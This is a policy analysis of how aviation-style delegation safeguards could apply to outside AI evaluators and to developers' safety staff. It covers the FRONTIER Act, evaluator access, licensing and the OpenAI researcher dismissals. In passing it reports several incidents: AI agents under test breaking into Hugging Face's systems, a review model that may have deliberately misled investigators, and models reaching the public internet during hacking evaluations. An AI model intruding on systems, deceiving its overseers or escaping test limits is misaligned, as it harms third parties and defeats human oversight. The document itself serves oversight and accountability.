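When a regulator withdraws authority, it should also set the conditions for returning it, before the company and the regulator's own overworked staff start pressing for a decision. The inspector general wanted the FAA's criteria to be specific and measurable, and wanted some of them to come from the team that oversees Boeing's ODA.

Before getting its authority back, the company should have to show that it has removed the cause of the withdrawal. For the 787, the FAA could have required a complete "first article inspection" for every section of the fuselage, which checks early production to confirm that a process can make parts that match the design. The inspector general found a complete inspection for only one of seven sections, and that was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. Boeing had been repairing individual aircraft without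 proving that its production process worked.

For each level of severity, the regulator should also specify how far the number of faults must fall and how long it must stay down. An office that did not propose returning the authority should do the calculation, since the FAA official who saw an improvement in 2023 also drafted the request.

A separate condition for restoring authority should cover pressure on assessors. The managers behind that request did not know that the FAA was still investigating allegations of interference at Boeing. By the time of the audit, the agency had closed only 14 of 34 cases, after an average of 335 days each. A regulator could refuse to restore a function while any serious allegation about it remained open, as long as it set a deadline for resolving the allegation. It should also keep any working arrangement that has reduced pressure. When the FAA took over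 final inspections, it stopped Boeing from presenting aircraft without notice, and unit members need the same protection.

The next step would be a trial in which the regulator and the assessor examine some of the same items. The regulator should decide beforehand how many items to include and how large a difference between the two sets of findings it will accept, and it should publish the results. It should return authority only for the function the trial covered, and continue to do a random share of that work itself. It should also state which findings would make it withdraw the authority again, such as a serious defect that the assessor should have seen but passed.

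Fixed criteria can encourage a company to concentrate on whatever the regulator measures. The regulator should therefore be free to refuse to restore a company's authority, provided it explains why, even when the company has met every condition. An official who wants to waive a condition should have to explain the decision in public before the regulator restores authority.

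## Applying the safeguards to outside AI evaluators

Outside AI evaluators depend on the companies they assess, often more for access than for money. Unlike a notified body, which can buy a heart valve and test it, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model or see how the developer's own staff use it. US federal law gives evaluators no right to this access, so developers set the conditions and need not invite back an evaluator they find too critical.

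### Access by negotiation

The AI developer and the outside evaluator negotiate a contract for each evaluation, and the terms vary even for the same evaluator. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which examined the danger from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. Readers can therefore take the conclusions as METR's own, although a company could still withhold evidence needed to check them.

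Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much an outside assessment can establish. At the lower levels, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the evaluator relies less on the company's claims and examines the whole company, and at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing work at level 1, recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A favourable level 1 report can therefore be no more reliable than the information the developer supplied.

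Evaluators have begun to write standard terms for their work. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Developers are also offering advice, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Common terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an evaluator that asks for less. But AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, not how safe a model has to be.

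The workforce of outside evaluators is small. In late 2026, METR assigned six people to work inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research assigned six to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI has also signed an agreement with METR, so one non-profit assesses two direct competitors. If six developers each needed two separate teams of six, the field would have to find 72 people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that build them.

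### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

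OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the quality of its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report, which METR did not see beforehand and did not check.

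The original plan allowed two days on site. METR worked at first from about 285 transcripts (records of the agents' actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI twice invited the team back and eventually provided more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the contract did not oblige it to extend the work, so a less cooperative company could have stopped after two days.

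OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. In return, METR negotiated a useful protection, a statement on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Any evaluator could ask for such a statement, and its absence would be informative.

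METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. New York's garages went easy on cars because they wanted the owners' repair business, and an evaluator that charges nothing can have a similar motive if it needs the developer's permission for its next study.

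The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Aviation has no close equivalent to this problem. Evaluators could repeat part of the analysis with a different company's model, but sending the transcripts to a competitor would create a security problem. They could avoid that by running an open-weight model on a machine at the developer's premises.

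### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord later that month. The accord commits the companies to using independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings, but it is voluntary.

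Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a METR team, which would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

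OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Under one of these, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will check whether models in training, testing or internal use try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo's access has a defined scope, but OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

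Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He thought they might satisfy the White House accord, the commitment OpenAI cited, and that seems a fair reading. By the end of November, OpenAI had kept its promise in part. Outsiders can now observe a model's development for months, a large improvement on six days, but only within an agreed project. Neither company has accepted a duty that a regulator could enforce.

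### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed attempt to create such a duty is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

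The auditor compares the company's conduct with its own published framework and needs no federal licence. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and must hold a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO's work also covers models that the company uses only internally.

An IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit a finding before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must submit a supplementary report within seven days of that conclusion.

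The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes its determination, so an evaluator that takes three weeks to decide has not missed the deadline.

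The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order can take effect before the Secretary has made a full finding, but it lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it. The FAA could not produce such criteria when its officials wanted to return Boeing's authority.

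Outside an emergency, the IVO has much less power than a unit member at Boeing. The developer doesn't need its approval to release a model. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations add a duty, the developer can also decline the IVO's recommendations as long as it reports what it intends to do. This makes the scheme less effective at preventing dangerous releases, but it may also make the IVO's work more honest, because nobody will be pressing it to approve a model in time for a release date.

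### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan for assessing developers was misleading, or that the IVO has departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence from the AI industry, used obsolete methods, or neglected its duties under the bill. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

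That last ground gives an IVO a strong reason to report what it finds. It may also encourage defensive reports with dozens of recommendations, so that the IVO can point to a paragraph about whatever goes wrong later. The ground about obsolete methods is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, and aviation law has no close equivalent.

The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, and it protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over the disasters they fail to prevent. The main sanction is therefore revoking an IVO's licence. Regulations could and should add milder corrective measures, because a regulator with only two or three IVOs would be slow to make a finding that forced it to remove one.

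### Who chooses and who pays

The developer hires both the auditor and the IVO. For the annual audit, the bill forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. It has no comparable rule on IVO fees, but it requires the Under Secretary to write regulations on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs disclose their funding sources. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one when the contract ends.

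This is the bill's most serious weakness. Gujarat also recertified its auditors and had a rule on rotation, but the audit reports were unreliable until the plants stopped choosing their own auditors. However, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Congress could learn from those reports that developers were shopping around, but it would then have to act. The first report is due a year after enactment, probably before any developer has had to hire an IVO.

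### The bill's rivals

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that H.R. 9925 was proposed on 23 July with five original cosponsors. Congress has been slow to act on AI. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

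The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors released the earlier proposal as a 269-page draft for comment in June (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations for developers has no end date and expressly covers outside auditing.

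According to Lau and colleagues, California's governor signed two bills in early September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, under which the state will certify outside evaluators and keep a register of AI auditors. The federal bill could affect California because it would block state rules that place new obligations on developers. A state could perhaps still certify evaluators as long as it did not require anyone to hire them.

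Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would not require evaluators to be licensed. The Next Web reported in October 2026, after Politico had published the draft, that under it the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order before a court reviews it. Not requiring licences would let evaluators start sooner and avoid a bottleneck like the one in European medical devices, but the government would have no licence to withdraw from a bad evaluator. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws.

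The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers have been able to sign since 2025, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't explain what that means in practice. A developer can go without an outside evaluator if it has searched and found nobody qualified. Few evaluators are available, so this exception could apply quite often.

### Which safeguards carry over

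Each safeguard in the table is judged by whether it could be applied to outside evaluators with the people, standards and legal powers that exist in late 2026.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retained authority | Usable if changed | Almost everything about a new frontier model is novel, so the government can keep only a short list of decisions |
| Independent payment | Usable if changed | There are too few developers for caps on fees, but a levy would work |
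| Rotation of evaluating organisations | Not yet usable | There are too few qualified teams to replace one another |
| Re-checks | Usable now for test results; not yet for overall judgements of safety | A developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, but no standard settles how safe is safe enough |
| Direct reporting to government | Usable now | A contract can permit it |
| Licensing | Usable if changed | An examiner can test particular skills, but not whether an evaluator can ensure that a model is safe |

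### A short list for the government

An aviation regulator should not delegate findings that are novel, severe and hard to reverse. Most important findings about a frontier model are all three, but no government has the staff to make them all. A government can instead keep for itself the decisions that outside evaluators have no mandate to make.

One question is how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO applying this test might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic. Two competent evaluators could disagree widely, and neither would be elected. The Under Secretary could narrow the question by setting maximum risk levels or by listing the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires.

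The government should also settle serious disputes between an evaluator and a developer. The bill lets the Secretary intervene when a catastrophe is imminent, but not when both sides expect the danger to arrive in a year. Letting the Under Secretary order a specific remedy in such cases would fill this gap. This would take perhaps a few dozen specialists, which is more realistic than building an agency able to evaluate every model.

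Changes to a model can invalidate an earlier finding, as the redesign of MCAS did. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat the conclusion as expired when an assumption no longer holds. These assumptions might include which safeguards are in operation, which tools the model can use and who has access to it. The developer's engineers should have to report any change to these conditions, since an IVO can send its supplementary report only if it knows about the change.

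### Too few clients for a fee cap

Financial auditing rules limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client. EU rules treat more than 15% over three consecutive years as a threat to independence that the firm must discuss with a listed client, and British rules use a limit of 10%. The same caps would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. If every client pays the same, a firm needs at least seven clients to stay under 15%, because six would each supply 16.7%. Under a 10% cap it needs at least ten, and more if some clients pay more than others.

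Six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. An evaluator that worked for all six at equal fees would have a monopoly, and each client would supply about 17% of its fees, which is above the 15% limit. If three evaluators shared the six companies equally, each client would supply half of its evaluator's fees.

Evaluators could meet a cap by earning money elsewhere. An evaluator with two developers as clients, each paying $3 million a year, would need a total income of at least $20 million under a 15% cap, including $14 million from other sources. Under a 10% cap, it would need $24 million from other sources. A large consulting firm can easily meet either cap, and Anthropic is already working with Accenture as an evaluator. But big consultancies may hope to sell other services to a developer or build products on its models, and studies of outside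 monitors found that they were more lenient when they had such hopes. A cap for such firms should count all business between the firm and the developer.

METR avoided the fee problem in its OpenAI investigation by refusing payment, but this means relying on donors, and few organisations could do the same. Donors may also have interests in the industry, so an evaluator should publish its main sources of income and any support in kind, such as free use of a developer's models.

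A levy on developers is the better way to fund evaluators in the long term. The government would charge each developer according to its size and pay evaluators from the fund, so no evaluator would have a developer as a client. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees towards the cost of registering them, and Congress could add a charge for evaluation. The government or an independent body should then assign the evaluators.

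### What could stand in for rotation

An evaluator has to learn a developer's internal tools, training methods and staff, and rotating to a new organisation would discard that knowledge. With so few teams, rotation might also only move the same people among the same companies.

A fixed term that the developer cannot end early would provide some of the benefit. An evaluator with a three-year term, for example, could publish an unwelcome report without losing access the next month. Someone other than the developer should choose the next evaluator.

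Evaluators can also change the leader and part of the team after each major project. A developer could use two evaluators at once, each responsible for different risks but required to repeat a small part of the other's work. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors could be adapted to work this way. Because the field is small, the evaluators would know one another, so a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute should do some of the repeat work.

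Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Narrow cooling-off periods are practical now. For example, someone who leaves OpenAI for an evaluator could assess Google's models immediately and OpenAI's after a year.

### Repeating the tests

Re-checks are easier for AI than for aircraft in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and a second evaluator can run the same test on it hundreds of times. The developer should also keep the instructions, tools and safeguards used in the original test, since changing any of them can change the result.

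Repeating the analysis is harder because METR's transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the AI had misread 5% of the transcripts, a random check of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. But one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading 59 transcripts of one million tokens each would take about 2,950 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A re-check would have to concentrate on the passages behind the main conclusions and use a different model to look for evidence that the first one overlooked.

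Results can also differ without anyone making a mistake. METR reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software tasks depended heavily on how it analysed the results. Evaluators should choose their methods of analysis before the test and publish them, so that a second team can tell whether it disagrees about the facts or the method. METR has started to write down its methods in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and assess whether its agents could do serious harm undetected.

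The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but it does not require a different IVO to do it. It should, because an evaluator checking its own work is likely to repeat its errors. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, which would be worth creating once there are enough evaluations to inspect.

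### Reporting to the government directly

A developer could immediately add a clause to its contracts with outside evaluators that lets them report a serious danger to a named government body without asking permission. The clause should cover the evaluator's individual employees as well as its managers, because managers may worry more about losing access. It should also protect good-faith reports that turn out to be mistaken.

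Every contract should also give evaluators the right to explain the limits of their investigation, as Apollo can at OpenAI. If a developer refuses to let evaluators see how it uses a model internally, the public should at least know that nobody checked. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to describe such limits in their reports.

A law would still be better than a contract, because a developer can decline to sign a contract. Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and one of them said the company had objected to how they communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

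### Licensing what examiners can test

To license an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must find that its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable levels of risk in the models it assesses. Nobody can honestly make that finding in 2026. Brundage and colleagues say the higher levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and even the best evaluators' methods still change from year to year. An official who applied that standard strictly would license nobody. Very large developers would then never have to hire an IVO, because the duty begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity to take on work.

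Narrower licences would be more useful. One organisation might qualify to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and another to examine how well a developer controls its own agents. The bill allows IVOs to subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so a group of them could cover the whole field. Licences should be short at first, perhaps two years, because the methods will probably need replacing by then.

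Before granting a licence, examiners could test competence well by giving applicants several models, some with a hidden flaw and some without, and recording which applicants find the flaws and how many false alarms they raise. Researchers already train models with deliberate flaws to study them, and laboratories take similar proficiency tests. Passing would show only that an evaluator could find the kinds of flaws the examiner had thought of. The examiner would also need new models each time, because the old answers would soon leak.

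Withdrawing an evaluator's licence will remain difficult while only a few organisations hold one. A government institute that does some evaluations itself could take over urgent work for a few months, much as the FAA took over Boeing's final inspections. Without such an institute, the threat of withdrawal is not very credible.

### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have good reasons to be careful with outside evaluators. An evaluator embedded in a company may learn how it trains its models and then do similar work for a competitor, and even an honest person can find it hard to forget a useful idea. Some safety findings are also dangerous, because describing how to get around a safeguard helps anyone who wants to do so.

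Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. They suggest letting only part of an evaluator's team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar restrictions, including limits on taking notes and removing documents during the annual audit. These limits can make the audit harder to re-check, because an auditor without notes may be unable to show how it reached a conclusion. The developer could keep the auditor's notes under seal at its own offices, where the government could inspect them.

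Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in a security update (METR, 2026) that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, others had searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Evaluations can also cause accidents. OpenAI reported that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking abilities, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute.

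These incidents justify security requirements for evaluators, which would fit naturally in a licence, but they don't justify keeping evaluators out. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests, so developers' systems are not safe either. Working on the developer's premises also removes much of the risk, because the evaluator doesn't need to store the model or the most sensitive records.

The objection about delay is reasonable when evaluators see a model only just before release. A two-month test would then hold up the release, unless the company released the model without waiting. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late testing also misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Apollo does outside evaluations and so stands to benefit from more of them, but the Hugging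 Face attack supports the argument, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Evaluators who are present throughout development can do most of their work before the release date. They will still cause some delay, especially when they find a serious fault in the last few weeks. A developer can reasonably ask for fixed deadlines so that an evaluator cannot delay a release indefinitely by requesting more tests. If the evaluator has found a serious fault by the deadline, the developer should fix it before releasing the model.

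## Applying the safeguards to safety staff inside AI developers

Outside evaluators see only part of what a developer knows about its models. The developer's safety staff see more, and sooner, because they test models during training and investigate incidents as they happen. Like Boeing's unit members, they judge products that their employer sells. The main difference is that no regulator has designated them.

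### What safety staff assess and who can overrule them

The jobs of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 give a fair idea of what safety staff do. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, describes these jobs. Tomek Korbak studied monitorability, meaning how well people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend.

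Findings like these inform decisions about releasing a model or using it inside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains, although the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the equivalent decisions.

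A safety researcher at either company therefore only gives advice, whereas a unit member at Boeing can hold up a certificate by refusing to make a finding. Leaders who can overrule an unfavourable finding have less need to pressure the researcher to change it. But they may still prefer that nobody writes it down, especially if outside evaluators or a court could read it later.

Developers also have internal policies on reporting concerns. OpenAI has published one and runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised protection from retaliation, and directed complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised that agreements not to criticise the company would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. These policies resemble the internal half of the FAA's complaint procedure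 but lack the other half, in which a regulator reviews the company's answer.

Because no regulator has designated these employees, their findings have no legal force. Nobody outside the company approves their appointment or the manual they work from, and federal law sets no penalty for a manager who interferes with their work. A developer can also dismiss them without telling any government.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

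The *Wall Street Journal* reported the three dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's separate investigation. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

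On 9 October, OpenAI added that an investigation had established the violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" but did not give further details of what the researchers had done.

The researchers had published their letter the day before. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, that the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow those policies as they stood.

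Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

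All three denied leaking information for a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's newest models. They also wrote that they never had a chance to answer a rumour about a memo to the board.

More broadly, Korbak and colleagues feared that the abrupt dismissals, and the way the company communicated about them, had made their former colleagues still at OpenAI afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, nobody would know what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give evaluators ongoing access.

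The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break a rule on sensitive information while doing an assigned job, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in how others see their conduct. The claim that colleagues are frightened is easier to test than either side's claim about motive. Someone outside the company could run an anonymous survey like the FAA's, asking staff whether they now avoid contacts they would have considered normal in the summer.

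### Later developments

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the dispute that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The questions covered what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

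By then more details of the alleged misconduct had emerged. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had also supplied one of METR's investigators. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, but because the messages were set to disappear, it is hard for either side to prove whether they did.

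The lawmakers also said that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers said the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the employees could report concerns to senior managers, but nobody outside the company could make those managers act.

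Republican state attorneys general had seen the risk of reprisals before the dismissals. In a letter about the attack in August, they demanded that no one at OpenAI face "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing, as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported. That demand covered only protected whistleblowing, and much of what safety staff do falls outside the law's protection. The later evidence is more reassuring about the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

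### The same dispute under aviation rules

Suppose the three researchers had been unit members at an aircraft maker and METR had still been a private evaluator. The table applies AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law, and the FAA's 2024 notice on interference to the conduct that either side or the lawmakers described. The first row is hypothetical because neither side has described a report to a government.

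| Conduct | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the regulator that outside investigators lacked evidence | Yes | Unit members may speak to FAA staff for any purpose |
| Warning executives about poor monitoring during tests | Probably, if a safety rule required the monitoring | AIR21 covers reports to an employer about alleged violations of aviation safety law |
| Giving information to METR's investigators | Not under the right to contact the regulator | METR is a private organisation |
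| Discussing monitorability with other companies | No | The employer decides what its staff may share with competitors |
| Opening an executive's email by accident and reporting it | No | The report concerns access to data, not safety or interference |

Korbak's contacts with METR might still have had some protection if his designated duties had included helping outside investigators. Punishing him for carrying out those duties could then count as interference with the work itself, and the FAA's definition doesn't require anyone to file a complaint first. But an investigator would have to establish what the duty covered, and a duty to answer METR's questions would not allow him to share everything he knew.

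The executives' reported reply about shipping on time could count as interference under the FAA's notice, but a remark about a deadline would probably not meet the statute's "blatant or egregious" test.

Under aviation rules, the company would still have investigated first, as OpenAI did, but an FAA review would have followed. A dismissed employee could also have complained to the Department of Labor. If the three had complained on 1 October, the FAA's normal deadlines would have required an answer by about 29 January 2027. The 90-day limit for a claim under AIR21 would have expired on 30 December, a month earlier.

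To decide whether the employer had met its burden of proof under AIR21, the investigator would want to see the written policy in force on the day of each message, any approvals from managers, and examples of how the company had treated others who did the same thing. A company that had consistently enforced a clear rule could win, because a right to report danger does not excuse unrelated misconduct.

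A right to speak to a regulator does not automatically extend to a private evaluator, for good reasons. Officials risk criminal penalties if they leak trade secrets, while usually only a contract restrains an evaluator, who may soon work for the company's competitors. A private evaluator also cannot order a remedy. In AI, however, evaluators often understand the technology better than officials do, so a rule that protects only conversations with the government leaves some of the most useful ones unprotected.

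### What the law protects in 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific American law. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports or retaliate against the employees who make them.

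SB 53's protection for safety staff depends on what they report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise the law for protecting safety disclosures only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That threshold applies to reports of danger, but the law also protects employees who reasonably believe the developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by not following its published safety framework. This second ground is easier to use because the employee has to compare a document with the company's conduct rather than forecast a disaster.

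SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports each quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In court, the burden of proof is the same as under AIR21. The three OpenAI researchers probably held the kind of job the law covers, but messages to METR or Redwood would not count as reports to a protected recipient. Their warnings to managers could count if they concerned a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

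New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, regulates frontier developers but does not protect their staff. Legislators dropped a clause that did so from an earlier version. Staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is unusually broad. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. They must report to a supervisor or a public body, and in most cases the employee must first try to notify the employer.

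The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. Since August 2026, the directive has protected workers, contractors and former staff who report such violations internally or to an authority, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. If a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. It is much less clear how far these protections would help a researcher employed in San Francisco. The directive also allows a company to have an outside party run its internal channel. A developer could therefore appoint an evaluator to receive reports, and reports made to that private organisation would then be protected.

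No equivalent federal law covered AI staff as of August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of law, security vulnerabilities, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill, sponsored by Senator Chuck Grassley, was still in committee in June 2026, although 22 whistleblower and AI groups supported it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

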